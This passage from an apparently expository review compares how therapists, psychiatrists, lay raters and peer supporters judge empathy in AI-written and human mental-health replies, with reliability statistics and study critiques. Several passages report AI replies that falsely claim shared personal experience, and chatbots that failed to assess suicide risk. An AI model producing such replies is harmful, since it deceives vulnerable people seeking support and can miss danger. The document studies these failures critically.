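Here z is the test score that corresponds to the p-value, and n is the number of raters. An r of 0 means no preference, and researchers commonly call 0.5 a large effect. For overall liking of ChatGPT's answers, the therapists' p-value of 0.0102 gives a z of 2.32 and an r of 0.48. The crowd workers' p-value of about 0.0000000006 gives a z of 6.08 and an r of 0.50. The two groups therefore preferred ChatGPT about equally strongly, even though their p-values differ by a factor of more than ten million.

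The same conversion for two of the items gives these values of r, where positive numbers favour the AI:

| Item | Model | Crowd workers | Therapists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging and supportive | ChatGPT | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| | Gemini | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| | Llama | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Overall liking | ChatGPT | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| | Gemini | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| | Llama | 0.60 | 0.35 |

These figures are approximate, partly because the test leaves out raters who gave both answers the same score, but they show no general tendency for therapists to judge AI more harshly. Wang, Keedy and colleagues reasonably call their own threshold overly conservative. The usual correction for 18 tests would put it near 0.0028, and eight of the therapists' comparisons would meet that threshold.

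The sample of 23 therapists is large enough to show that these therapists leaned toward the AI answers, but too small to show whether therapists lean that way less than laypeople do. The margin of error on the therapists' average preference is about 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for the crowd workers. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups only if their average preferences differed by about 0.6 standard deviations, which is a large difference, so the therapists' less favorable view of Llama could easily be due to chance.

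Each therapist also rated answers to only three questions, so together they covered at most 69 of the 90, leaving at least 21 with no therapist rater. This makes it impossible to tell whether therapists and laypeople liked the same individual answers. The researchers recruited the therapists through mailing lists and word of mouth, which may have brought in people with similar training.

A second study supports the finding that clinicians don't rate AI replies lower when they don't know which replies are AI. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 licensed mental health clinicians compared AI replies with an expert's replies to readers of a newspaper advice column. They gave the AI higher scores for emotional empathy (3.45 against 3.05 out of 5) and motivational empathy (3.66 against 3.27). The AI also scored higher on scientific quality and cognitive empathy, but those differences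 were smaller and could be due to chance. This study also fell short of its planned sample, and each clinician read only two or three pairs of replies on average.

### Liking the answer but wanting a therapist

Crowd workers in the study by Wang, Keedy and colleagues rated the AI answers higher, but 76% then said they would rather take a mental health question to a human therapist. Another 16% had no preference, and 9% moderately preferred a chatbot. Still, more than 40% said they were likely to use a chatbot for such questions.

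According to the paper's abstract, therapists also preferred human support, but they answered a different question, about what they would recommend to patients. About a quarter would recommend a chatbot for general information about mental health, but 70% were "extremely unlikely" to recommend one for the kind of advice people get in a therapy session. One therapist wrote that "several of my current clients have had terrible experiences" after reaching a chatbot in a crisis.

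These opinions are consistent with the ratings, because someone can prefer a chatbot's paragraph and still want a therapist who will remember them next week, notice if they get worse and answer for mistakes. Like the forum physicians' replies, the therapists' public answers don't reliably show what they would say to their own clients.

### Two psychiatrists and two volunteers

In one comparison, lay raters were stricter than psychiatrists. In February 2026, Wang, Ma and colleagues put 48 questions to eight chatbots for *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information* (2026). The questions came from published research, Google searches, and patients and families at a hospital in Lanzhou, China. Two psychiatrists scored the empathy of all 384 replies from 1 to 5, without knowing which chatbot had written them, and settled disagreements with a senior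 colleague. Two volunteers with no medical background did the same "from the viewpoint of potential users", and a third volunteer helped settle disagreements.

The table gives the share of each chatbot's replies that scored 4 or 5.

| Chatbot | Psychiatrists | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 54.2% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.8% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 29.2% | 4.2% |
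| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Think | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Think | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The psychiatrists gave a high score to 28% of all replies, and the volunteers to 12%. But the two groups ranked the eight chatbots in a similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.74. Both put Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 at the top, with no significant difference between them. They disagreed further down the ranking. For example, the psychiatrists scored GPT-5.2 Think significantly higher than GPT-5.2, while the volunteers scored the two about the same.

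Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists may care more about appropriate reassurance and professional boundaries, and the public more about warmth. But each group had two regular raters, so simpler explanations are just as likely. One habitually strict volunteer could account for much of the gap. The psychiatrists agreed well with each other before discussion, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.808 across everything they rated, but the researchers give no such figure for the volunteers. The replies were in English and hard to read, so if the volunteers spoke Chinese at home, they may have missed some of the warmth. Most of the questions were requests for information, and a good answer to a question about medication may not need to be very empathic.

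### Imagining that the reply is for you

In the studies so far, raters judged replies to somebody else. Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026), in *Empathy on Demand*, asked 431 crowd workers to imagine that a stranger on social media had written them one of six comments, ranging from "You are a loser" to "You deserve to die". After 20 seconds, participants were told that they had reached out for support and received a reply. Each person rated three replies in random order, one each from GPT-4o, a layperson and a mental health professional.

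The scale items were in the first person, such as "I feel heard". GPT-4o's replies averaged 5.43 out of 7 for feeling heard, compared with 4.39 for the laypeople's and 4.15 for the professionals'. For feeling able to cope, the averages were 5.45, 3.96 and 3.83, in the same order. When participants chose a favourite from the three replies, 68% chose GPT-4o's, rising to 81% for the severe comments. The length of the replies didn't explain the differences.

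This puts the participants between observers and recipients. They could consult their own reaction instead of working out how a reply would affect someone else, as observers must. But they were reacting to an imagined insult, and people may be bad at predicting what would comfort them when they are really frightened. An insult from a stranger also has no history, unlike Ruth's quarrel with her sister, so there is little for a kind reply to get wrong.

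Participants didn't face the consequences of following the advice either. In a sample reply to a severe comment, GPT-4o drafted a message to send to the harasser, ending "Wishing you kindness and understanding", and then mentioned reporting and blocking. Sending that message might calm the harasser or invite another threat. On the coping scale, participants rated whether the reply "helps me to make a plan of action and follow it", but they answered before they could have followed any plan, so their scores don't show that anyone coped better.

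Bergner and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 239 participants who had experienced verbal harassment online, and the results were much the same. This strengthens the findings, since these participants could compare the scenario with their own experience. But the survey's example of harassment included any "rude" comment, so many of them may never have faced anything like a death threat.

The professionals may have scored low partly because the study looked only at single replies. One of them wrote "Let us process together how this comment has made you feel", which invites a conversation that the format didn't allow.

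### Therapists reading whole conversations

In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) scripted two conversations, each with five or six messages from a person seeking help. In one, the person is caught between a girlfriend and disapproving parents. In the other, someone describes depression and social anxiety, then starts to talk about suicide. Seventeen licensed therapists first typed their own responses to each message. They then read the responses that ChatGPT, Pi and Replika had given to the same messages in May 2024 and said aloud what they thought.

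The therapists said the chatbots were good at validating feelings and reflecting them back, which is roughly what empathy scales measure. They mainly complained that the chatbots gave advice without enough information. One therapist pointed out that the chatbot had no information about whether the man had met his girlfriend last week or three years ago. Another said that advising someone to reason with his parents would only show a lack of understanding if his father's word is final in the family.

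The researchers found the same contrast when they coded the conversations. On average, therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times and made 3.0 suggestions, while chatbots asked 3.4 times and made 7.4 suggestions. The chatbots also reassured people more often (1.6 times versus 0.2) and wrote over three times as many words.

The therapists were most alarmed by the conversation about suicide. They would have asked whether the person had a plan and the means to carry it out, then told the person firmly what to do. The chatbots whose replies they read didn't assess the risk properly and became vague when the therapists wanted them to be direct. Only three of seven chatbots the researchers tested gave a specific emergency phone number.

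Therapists' preferences also changed with the situation. For the family conflict, they tended to rank Pi first and ChatGPT last, though the differences could be due to chance. For the suicidal person, they ranked ChatGPT first. Several had found ChatGPT robotic, so a conversational style seems to have mattered less to them when someone was in danger.

This study did not compare chatbots and therapists fairly. The 17 therapists knew they were reading chatbot replies, though not from which chatbots, and had just written their own answers. They did not read another therapist's conversation, in which they might also have found plenty to criticise. The conversations were also scripted, so the person's next message was the same whatever the chatbot asked, and a chatbot that asked a good question could not use the answer.

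### The question, the format or the profession?

The wording of the question clearly matters, because the same professionals can praise and fault the same replies. For *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 mental health professionals to rate answers to 100 questions from Counsel Chat, the site that Wang, Keedy and colleagues also used. Five professionals rated each answer, and they didn't know that AI had written some of them. Llama 3.3 scored higher than GPT-4 and Gemini for empathy (4.22 out of 5) and overall quality (4.29). But when the professionals were asked whether each answer gave advice that only a licensed professional should give, they said yes in 14% of judgements about Llama, compared with 7% for GPT-4 and 8% for Gemini.

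Much of the apparent disagreement between therapists and lay readers seems to be about advice. The professionals in *CounselBench* objected to answers that recommended therapy techniques, and the therapists in the study by Scholich and colleagues objected to suggestions that came too early. In other studies, advice probably raised the scores. An answer full of suggestions does well when raters judge whether it "answers the question", and among the three empathy-related scales used by participants who imagined being harassed, GPT-4o's lead was largest on recommending action. The same advice will therefore tend to raise a reply's score for helpfulness and lower its score for safety or timing.

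The format probably matters too, since raters who see only a single reply have little chance to notice that the writer never asks anything. The evidence for this is weaker, because the therapists who read whole conversations also knew that chatbots had written them and had to comment aloud, and either of these could have made them more critical. Nobody has separated these effects by showing therapists the same conversations, alongside some by human therapists, without saying who wrote them.

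There is least evidence that being a clinician in itself makes raters harsher. When therapists and crowd workers answered the same questions about single replies, they leaned toward AI about equally, and the two psychiatrists gave higher ratings than the two volunteers. But raters in these studies mostly judged tone and clarity, which takes no clinical training. Wang, Keedy and colleagues also checked beforehand that no answer contained harmful content, which excluded the cases where a therapist would be most likely to notice something a layperson missed. Lay readers might miss a chatbot's failure to ask a suicidal person about a plan, much as patients seemed to miss the problems that physicians flagged in ChatGPT's medical answers, but none of these studies tested this.

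## How do peer supporters judge support, and where do clinicians disagree with them?

Researchers have often studied what peer supporters write but have seldom asked peer supporters to rate it. Other people usually do the rating, often with a scheme called EPITOME. The closest comparison of peer supporters with professionals involved only 18 people. The two groups shared many principles but often disagreed about whether a particular conversation followed them. Peer supporters also routinely do some things that professionals usually avoid with clients, such as telling a personal story.

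### Scoring a reply with EPITOME

In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020), Sharma, Miner and colleagues worked with clinical psychologists to adapt empathy scales from face-to-face therapy to short written exchanges between peers. A rater reads a post and a reply, then gives the reply three scores, each 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong).

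Suppose a peer supporter answers Ruth, whose sister has stopped speaking to her: "It'll be all right. My brother and I didn't speak for a year after our dad died, and I felt sick with guilt. What happened? Just send her one line tonight." The table gives the scheme's examples and the scores this reply would probably get.

| What the rater looks for | Weak (1) | Strong (2) | Reply to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
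| Emotional reactions: warmth or concern that the supporter feels | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" | 1, for "It'll be all right" |
| Interpretations: an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying", or a description of a similar experience | 2, for the story about the brother |
| Explorations: questions about feelings or experiences the person hasn't mentioned | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" | 1, for "What happened?" |

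The reply scores 4 out of 6 in total. Asking Ruth whether she feels guilty about what she said would raise the score to 5. The advice adds no points, and a reply containing only advice would score 0. The story about the brother earns full marks for interpretation even if his quarrel was nothing like Ruth's, or never happened, because the rater sees only the text.

Eight crowd workers from Upwork, a freelancing site, used the scheme to score 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from TalkLife, a large peer-support network, and from mental health forums on Reddit. They were trained through 30 minutes to an hour of phone calls and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. The average kappa between pairs of workers was 0.69, which is good for a task where even communication experts often disagree about whether a reply shows understanding. But kappa measures only how consistently the workers applied the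 rules. Psychologists helped write those rules and crowd workers applied them, so the scores don't reflect the judgements of peer supporters or recipients. Sharma and colleagues explain that asking recipients for ratings in such a sensitive setting is difficult and ethically risky.

The researchers then trained a language model to predict the workers' scores. For interpretations, it matched the workers on 87.5% of the TalkLife replies in the test set. But about 79% of those replies had a score of 0, so a program that always answered 0 would have done nearly as well.

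### Likes, replies and followers

Sharma and colleagues used the model to score 235,000 TalkLife exchanges about mental health for empathy, and the average total was only 1.09 out of 6. The people who had asked for support gave 45% more likes to replies with strong empathy than to replies with none. They were also 79% more likely to follow a supporter within 24 hours if the reply had scored at least 1 rather than 0.

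These responses are valuable because they came from recipients. But the researchers didn't vary the replies experimentally, and supporters who write warm replies may differ in other ways, such as answering faster or being better known on the platform. A like is also weak evidence of whether the person felt better the next day.

Questions showed a different pattern. Replies with strong explorations received 44% fewer likes than replies with none, but 47% more written responses, which makes sense because a question calls for an answer. If a supporter asked Ruth what had happened with her sister, she might not click "like", but she could explain that her sister had asked for a month without contact. The supporter would need to know that before advising her. Training a system to collect likes could therefore discourage some of its most useful replies, and adding the three EPITOME scores together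 hides the fact that questions follow a different pattern.

*Machine and Human Understanding of Empathy in Online Peer Support* (Syed, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence from 100 practice sessions at Cheeseburger Therapy, a text-based service whose volunteers learn techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. In each session, one trainee supported another who talked about a real problem, so the recipients judging the replies were themselves peer supporters in training. They felt "heard and understood" in 85 sessions, yet the EPITOME model gave an average empathy score of only 1.69 out of 6.

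A percentage of satisfied people and an average score can't be compared directly. EPITOME was also designed to rate a single reply, whereas these helpers sent about 61 messages per session, many of which probably weren't meant to express empathy. Trainees may also have rated each other kindly. Their complaints are more informative. Some felt rushed or thought the helper had missed their main concern. Others complained of too many questions, or of helpers who kept repeating what they had already discussed. Specific questions and paraphrasing count toward a higher EPITOME score, so a helper could score higher by doing more of what these recipients disliked.

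### AI writing help for TalkLife supporters

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) also used EPITOME in a randomized trial of AI help for peer supporters, reported in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*. They recruited 300 TalkLife users and gave them all a short lesson in empathy. Each user then wrote replies to ten old TalkLife posts. A randomly chosen 139 could ask an AI system called HAILEY for sentences to insert or substitute, such as "It must be a real struggle!" in place of "Don't worry!"

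The trial compared replies using human judgments and scores from the EPITOME model. Fifty other TalkLife users read 1,390 pairs of replies to the same posts and chose the more empathic reply in each pair. They chose the one written with AI help 46.9% of the time and the unaided one 37.4% of the time, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, the AI-assisted reply won about 56% of the comparisons. EPITOME gave the assisted replies an average score of 1.77 and the unaided ones 1.48. The paper's headline result is this 19.6% increase, but the difference is 0.29 points on a scale that runs to 6.

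The EPITOME model and the TalkLife users both favoured HAILEY's suggestions, but they disagreed when another 30 participants could see EPITOME scores for their drafts instead of suggested sentences. The model scored these participants' replies much higher than those written with suggestions (2.24 against 1.77), while the TalkLife users preferred the replies written with suggestions (47.8% against 37.9%). Sharma and colleagues think that seeing the score may have led participants to concentrate on raising it. If so, they learned to write replies that scored higher without seeming more empathic to other people on the platform.

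The model and the TalkLife users also differed about replies that the AI wrote alone. The model scored these well above the replies people wrote with AI help (2.10 against 1.77), but the AI had been trained to raise that same score, so this is hardly independent evidence. TalkLife users found the two kinds about equally empathic, even though they could often tell that a computer had written the AI's replies. They attributed 36% of those replies to a person, compared with 65% of the assisted replies and 70% of the ones people wrote unaided.

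The TalkLife users are closer to peer supporters than most judges in earlier studies were, and some may have been seeking support on the platform themselves. But the researchers did not select them for their training or experience in supporting others. The users read posts by strangers, and the study had filtered out posts about suicide and self-harm.

One of the 37 participants who did not consult HAILEY or use its suggestions said that "the feedback would consistently assume I've been through the same thing," a problem that neither judge could detect. In one of the paper's examples, HAILEY could suggest "I know how difficult things can be at work". If a supporter who has never had a job clicks "insert", the reply falsely claims shared experience, and an EPITOME rater might score it higher for that.

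### Twelve peer supporters, six professionals

In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025), twelve peer supporters in Singapore, all with some training, each chatted by text for about half an hour with a client simulated by GPT-4o. The client worried about school, friendships and the future. Six professionals (four counsellors, a clinical psychologist and a medical social worker) then each watched recordings of two of these chats and commented as they watched. Two of the six also volunteered as peer supporters.

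The professionals found plenty to praise. They liked replies that repeated the client's own words back and invited the client to say more. One of them commended a supporter for writing "I appreciate your bravery in opening up to me". But they also found faults in many conversations:

- **Early advice.** Several supporters offered solutions before they understood the problem. This happened in short and long conversations alike, so lack of time doesn't explain it.
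- **Missed distress.** When the client mentioned wanting to "escape from all these", the professionals wanted the supporter to find out what that meant before moving toward solutions. Another supporter tried to distract the client by talking about leaves turning yellow.
- **Unsupported assumptions.** Supporters attributed feelings or motives to the client that the client hadn't expressed. One may have taken the client's agreement for real progress when the client was only trying to please.

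The professionals also judged 10 of the 12 conversations too demanding for someone in distress because the supporters wrote long or abstract messages or asked several questions at once.

The peer supporters and the professionals saw some of the same conversations differently. One supporter described trying to make the client feel "like they are in it together", and according to Sim and colleagues the supporters avoided giving advice. The professional who watched that supporter's conversation thought it moved too quickly and resembled coaching. Another supporter chose not to ask a second question after a vague answer, out of respect for the client's boundaries. The professionals criticized this supporter for making suggestions too early and leaving little room for reflection. Both groups value restraint but can disagree about whether a supporter has shown it, and someone reading a transcript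 may find it hard to tell whether a supporter was being tactful or inattentive.

The paper also compares peer supporters' and professionals' ratings of the simulated client. The two groups' scores correlated at 0.20 for how human it seemed and 0.18 for how realistic it was. They agreed on whether it seemed natural in 5 of the 12 conversations, slightly fewer than chance would predict. These figures don't measure disagreement about good support. The study has no comparable figure for that, because the peer supporters did not score the quality of their own replies.

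The study had few participants, so it is better at identifying possible disagreements than at showing how common they are. Only one professional reviewed each conversation, so one counsellor's strictness could be mistaken for a difference between professions. The simulated client was also unusually easy to please, and one professional found it implausible that someone in real distress would become "positive and happy" within 11 minutes. Nobody in distress received the replies, so the study can't show whether the early advice would have caused harm.

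### What both groups thought of the AI's suggestions

After each message from the client, GPT-4o offered the supporter three possible replies: a question to encourage reflection, an empathic statement, and some reassurance or guidance. Nine of the twelve supporters used at least one suggestion. On average, they used suggestions in 29% of their messages. Of the 36 uses, 21 reworded a suggestion, 9 combined several, and 6 sent one unchanged.

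Seven supporters said the suggestions broadly matched what they had learned in training. One found some suggestions "better than what [they] would have typed". But four thought the suggestions didn't fit the conversation well enough, and three found them generic or like a textbook. One worried that telling someone "I'm here for you, you are not alone" too early could make them dependent on the supporter.

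The professionals rated how well the suggestions followed the principles of peer support or psychological first aid, a method for helping people in acute distress. The average was 4.1 out of 7, barely above the middle of the scale. Even so, in three conversations a professional thought some suggestions were better than what the peer supporter had written. Like the supporters, the professionals complained of repetition and poor timing. They also disliked suggestions that moved to a solution too quickly, and approved when supporters adapted a suggestion to the conversation.

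So the two groups agreed more about the AI's suggestions than about the human replies. Neither group thought supporters should copy the suggestions word for word, and both disliked stock phrases, which are common in AI replies. One professional wondered whether a peer supporter with a scripted style was an AI that the researchers had planted.

### When a personal story is good support

A counsellor who had once fallen out with a brother would probably not tell Ruth about it, because the session is supposed to be about her. A peer supporter with the same history has good reason to tell her, because Ruth would learn from someone who doesn't claim to be an expert that they had been through a similar silence and that it ended. In the study by Sim and colleagues, three of the professionals accepted that encouragement, informal reassurance and limited self-disclosure can be appropriate in peer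 support even where they depart from counselling norms.

Peer support has its own limits on self-disclosure. *Artificial Allies* (Godeme, Hill and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard for peer support in which good practice includes active listening, empathy, validation and appropriate self-disclosure, while inappropriate self-disclosure is poor practice. The professionals in Singapore made a similar distinction. One of them praised a supporter who mentioned personal ways of coping without taking attention away from the client, but criticised another for writing "I am just like you too" and describing how they shared their own worries, because this didn't connect with the client's low mood. By either standard, the supporter who mentions the brother should soon return to Ruth.

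Sim and colleagues also argue that many professional standards come from Western psychology, which values putting feelings into words. In Singapore, where people often express distress indirectly, a brief practical check-in may be a familiar way to show care, while a long passage about feelings may seem excessive. This is a reasonable defence of some early advice, so the criticisms of six professionals aren't enough to determine what counts as good peer support. It is a weaker defence of ignoring a possible sign of danger, because peer supporters need to notice when someone may need more help than they can give, even if they don't have to do a formal risk assessment.

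Peers and professionals also write different kinds of support outside the laboratory. *One Question, Four Voices* (Ni, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 85 questions from people caring for relatives with dementia. Other carers told stories about their own experiences, and physicians gave short, practical advice within clinical limits. ChatGPT wrote long, formal, well-organised answers, which scored higher than the carers' answers for politeness and signs of emotional support but contained less storytelling. A second system could look up carers' past discussions before answering, but its replies hardly differed from ChatGPT's. The study used automated measures, some of them checked against human ratings, and did not ask carers which answers they found helpful. Its results still suggest that the choice of scale can determine which answers score higher, since a scale based on polite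 expressions of sympathy will tend to favour the AI and one based on lived experience will favour the carers.

Asking an AI to write like a peer only partly closes the gap. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) found that peer-like AI replies to carers still contained less personal narrative than replies from real carers, and used words related to anxiety about four times as often. An AI could add more stories, but it has no family, so any story about its own relatives would be false. Raters who don't know who wrote a reply might still give it credit for shared experience.

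### Have trained peers rated AI replies blind?

There appear to be no published studies in which trained peer supporters rated AI and human replies to people in distress without knowing which were which. This is a large gap because peer supporters might be the best at noticing when a reply sounds kind but false to someone who has been through the same thing.

Godeme and colleagues asked 13 professional peer supporters to guess whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 sentences, but not to rate how good the sentences were. Of these, 31 came from real peer-support conversations and 69 from GPT-4 Turbo. The peer supporters' accuracy was 36%, compared with 49% for nine people who worked with AI. The paper describes overall accuracy as below chance, but its measure gives only 60% credit for a correct "maybe" and none for "I don't know". Someone who guessed at random and answered "maybe"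 every time would score about 30%, so the peer supporters weren't necessarily worse than guessing.

The peer supporters were also somewhat more likely to think AI had written a sentence if the sentence broke the rules of good peer support. An "AI" label might therefore lower their ratings, as it did for lay readers.

Other studies put peers in the wrong role for this question or include no trained peers. In *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), two clinical psychologists blindly compared peer counsellors' sessions with AI versions, so clinicians were judging peers. For *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), researchers told three AI models to act as peer supporters, but crowd workers, 500 in all, rated the responses. In *The Role of AI in Peer Support for Young People*, Young, Jawara and colleagues (2024) had 622 young people judge unlabelled human and AI replies to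 requests for help, but these raters were peers only in age, not trained supporters. In *PeerPen* (2026), participants rated replies that an AI tool had written or revised for them as highly empathic, but the study had no unaided replies for comparison.

The TalkLife trial is therefore the closest we have to a blind test by peers. Its 50 judges preferred replies written by AI alone to unaided human replies, by 48.2% to 37.4%. But nobody checked whether the judges had any training, and the AI was a modified version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

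## How far do clinicians agree with one another?

Researchers who compare clinicians with crowd workers or patients usually average the clinicians' scores, which makes most sense if the clinicians broadly agree. But in one study, three psychiatrists who rated the same AI replies agreed only slightly about empathy, and even less about whether the replies respected the limits of what an AI should do. Clinicians in other studies agreed much more, mostly when they answered narrow questions or rated replies that differed a lot in quality.

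### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts in the voice of people with problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis and suicidal thoughts. They varied how severe each problem was and how openly the person described it. For example, a heavy drinker might admit to drinking far more than before, or mention only that mornings are hard and that their wife has been giving them looks. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts.

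The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales, scoring practice replies and discussing their differences. Each then rated all 360 replies alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for each factor and the average score from each psychiatrist.

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | A | B | C |
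|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
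| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every single-rater ICC is below 0.40, which is poor by the guideline that Jafari and colleagues use. For empathy, only about a fifth of the variation in scores comes from differences between the replies.

A rating's correlation with any other measure can't exceed the square root of the rating's reliability. One psychiatrist's empathy scores could therefore correlate at most about 0.45 with the recipients' later distress, and the average of all three psychiatrists' scores at most about 0.66.

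### How much of this is strictness?

These limits are probably too pessimistic, because the study used a form of ICC that counts differences in strictness as disagreement. Written in terms of variances, the two main forms for a single rater are:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{V_{\text{replies}}}{V_{\text{replies}} + V_{\text{strictness}} + V_{\text{rest}}} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{V_{\text{replies}}}{V_{\text{replies}} + V_{\text{rest}}}$$

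The last term, V<sub>rest</sub>, covers everything else that makes raters differ about a particular reply, including careless errors and real differences of opinion. Jafari and colleagues report the first form.

Consistency and agreement ICCs can differ widely for the same ratings. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) compared human experts' empathy ratings of nine AI models with ratings by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The consistency ICC was 0.906 and the agreement ICC was 0.474. Claude ranked the models much as the experts did but scored them 0.64 points higher on average.

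The psychiatrists also differed in strictness. Their average empathy scores were 4.19, 3.65 and 2.94, which have a variance of about 0.39. The consistency ICC ignores these differences. If we assume that each psychiatrist's scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across replies, the single-rater ICC rises from 0.20 to about 0.33. The upper limit on the correlation between one psychiatrist's scores and an outcome rises from 0.45 to about 0.57, and the limit for the average of three psychiatrists rises from 0.66 to about 0.77. These rough estimates suggest that strictness explains a good part of the poor agreement on empathy, though far from all of it.

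If the same psychiatrists rate every reply, the higher limit applies, because their strictness affects all the replies equally and can't change the ranking. If different psychiatrists rate different replies, a reply may score badly just because it went to a strict one, so the lower limit applies.

Differences in strictness can also make Krippendorff's alpha negative, even when raters agree on which replies are better. If one psychiatrist gives two replies 1 and 2, and another gives the same replies 4 and 5, they rank the replies identically, yet alpha for ordered scores is −0.2. Jafari and colleagues report an alpha of −0.203 for boundaries and interpret it as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others systematically scored it low. But the ICC for boundaries, though tiny, was reliably above zero, so on balance the psychiatrists ranked the replies in the same direction,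 if only weakly.

### Suicide and psychosis

Jafari and colleagues also measured how far the three scores for each reply were from their average. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 give a deviation of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The deviation was largest for replies at risk of reinforcing hallucinations (0.602) or supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598), followed by self-harm (0.566) and delusions (0.564). It was smallest for ADHD (0.461).

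The psychiatrists disagreed on every topic, and somewhat more on suicide than on ADHD. That difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.022), but it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The extreme cases are more worrying, since seven of the ten replies with the most disagreement concerned suicide or self-harm. An average score is least informative for these replies, and a developer could use the disagreement to identify which ones need more reviewers.

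Psychiatrists also disagree when they diagnose patients. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the diagnostic manual DSM-5 in which agreement between clinicians (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. Those clinicians could question the patient, while the psychiatrists in this study saw only one message and one reply.

### Three outlooks

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and concluded that the three had different clinical outlooks.

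Psychiatrist A put safety first, asking "could this hurt someone?" about each reply. A harmless reply generally passed, even if it could have helped more.

Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. B said a reply could be safe but "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat".

Psychiatrist C stressed culture and circumstances, since a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another. C wanted the AI to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional, because it can't know how isolated they are or whom they could turn to.

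This explains much of the disagreement about boundaries. C gave 92% of the replies a 2 because they lacked that reminder. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that A scored 4 for boundaries, C scored 163 as 2.

Jafari and colleagues attribute this disagreement to a conflict of values that discussion could not settle, but part of it seems to come from the question itself. The boundaries scale covers both whether the reply explains the AI's role and whether it recommends professional care, and A and C weighted these differently. If researchers asked about them separately, clinicians would probably agree on whether a reply says it comes from an AI, though they might still disagree about whether it should.

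Some disagreement also came from missing information. B pointed out that a rater has to imagine the recipient, and "I might imagine a different person than you do". If one psychiatrist pictured Ruth's sister waiting for a message and another pictured her wanting to be left alone, they could score the same advice very differently even if they held the same values. A fuller description of the recipient would reduce this kind of disagreement.

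In the study's rubric, a 5 for severity means "No foreseeable harm", but the paper takes C's scores for harm, the highest of the three, to mean that C found the replies the most harmful as well as the least adequate. If C followed the rubric, which appeared beside every reply, C considered the replies safer than the other two psychiatrists did, and B considered them the most harmful. C would then have been strict about empathy and boundaries but lenient about harm, which is harder to explain by a single outlook.

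The interviews help explain how psychiatrists might come to disagree, but they can't show how common each outlook is, because only one psychiatrist held each. All three trained in the United States, and they differed in specialty and experience. Psychiatrist A had four years' clinical experience and worked with children and adolescents, while B had thirteen years' and worked with adults. Another three psychiatrists might have agreed more, or disagreed about something else.

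### Does averaging help?

Jafari and colleagues argue that the disagreement is one that "neither aggregation nor larger annotator pools can resolve". Their own figures show that averaging does help in one sense. The ICC for empathy rises from 0.204 for one psychiatrist to 0.435 for the average of three, as the standard formula for the reliability of an average predicts:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,R_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1}$$

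R₁ is the reliability of one rater and *k* is the number of raters. By this formula, averaging the ratings of twelve similar psychiatrists would raise reliability to about 0.75 for empathy, but reaching the same level for boundaries would take 32. Recruiting that many would be hard but possible for a large AI company.

The average is more reliable, but whether it is also more useful depends on why the psychiatrists disagreed. If some were stricter than others, averaging works well, and researchers can also remove the difference by subtracting each psychiatrist's average from their ratings. Random errors, such as a tired psychiatrist misreading a reply, tend to cancel out as more people rate the reply. Neither remedy requires psychiatrists to change their views about good care.

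Averaging ratings hides real disagreement about what an AI should do. Suppose psychiatrists like B find the reminder "I'm an AI" cold, while psychiatrists like C insist on it. The average rating of the reminder then depends on how many of each the researchers hired. Hiring more psychiatrists makes the average more stable but doesn't reveal the split. Jafari and colleagues are right that averaging is a policy choice in such cases, and they suggest asking raters to state their outlook beforehand so that developers can see whose standard they are using.

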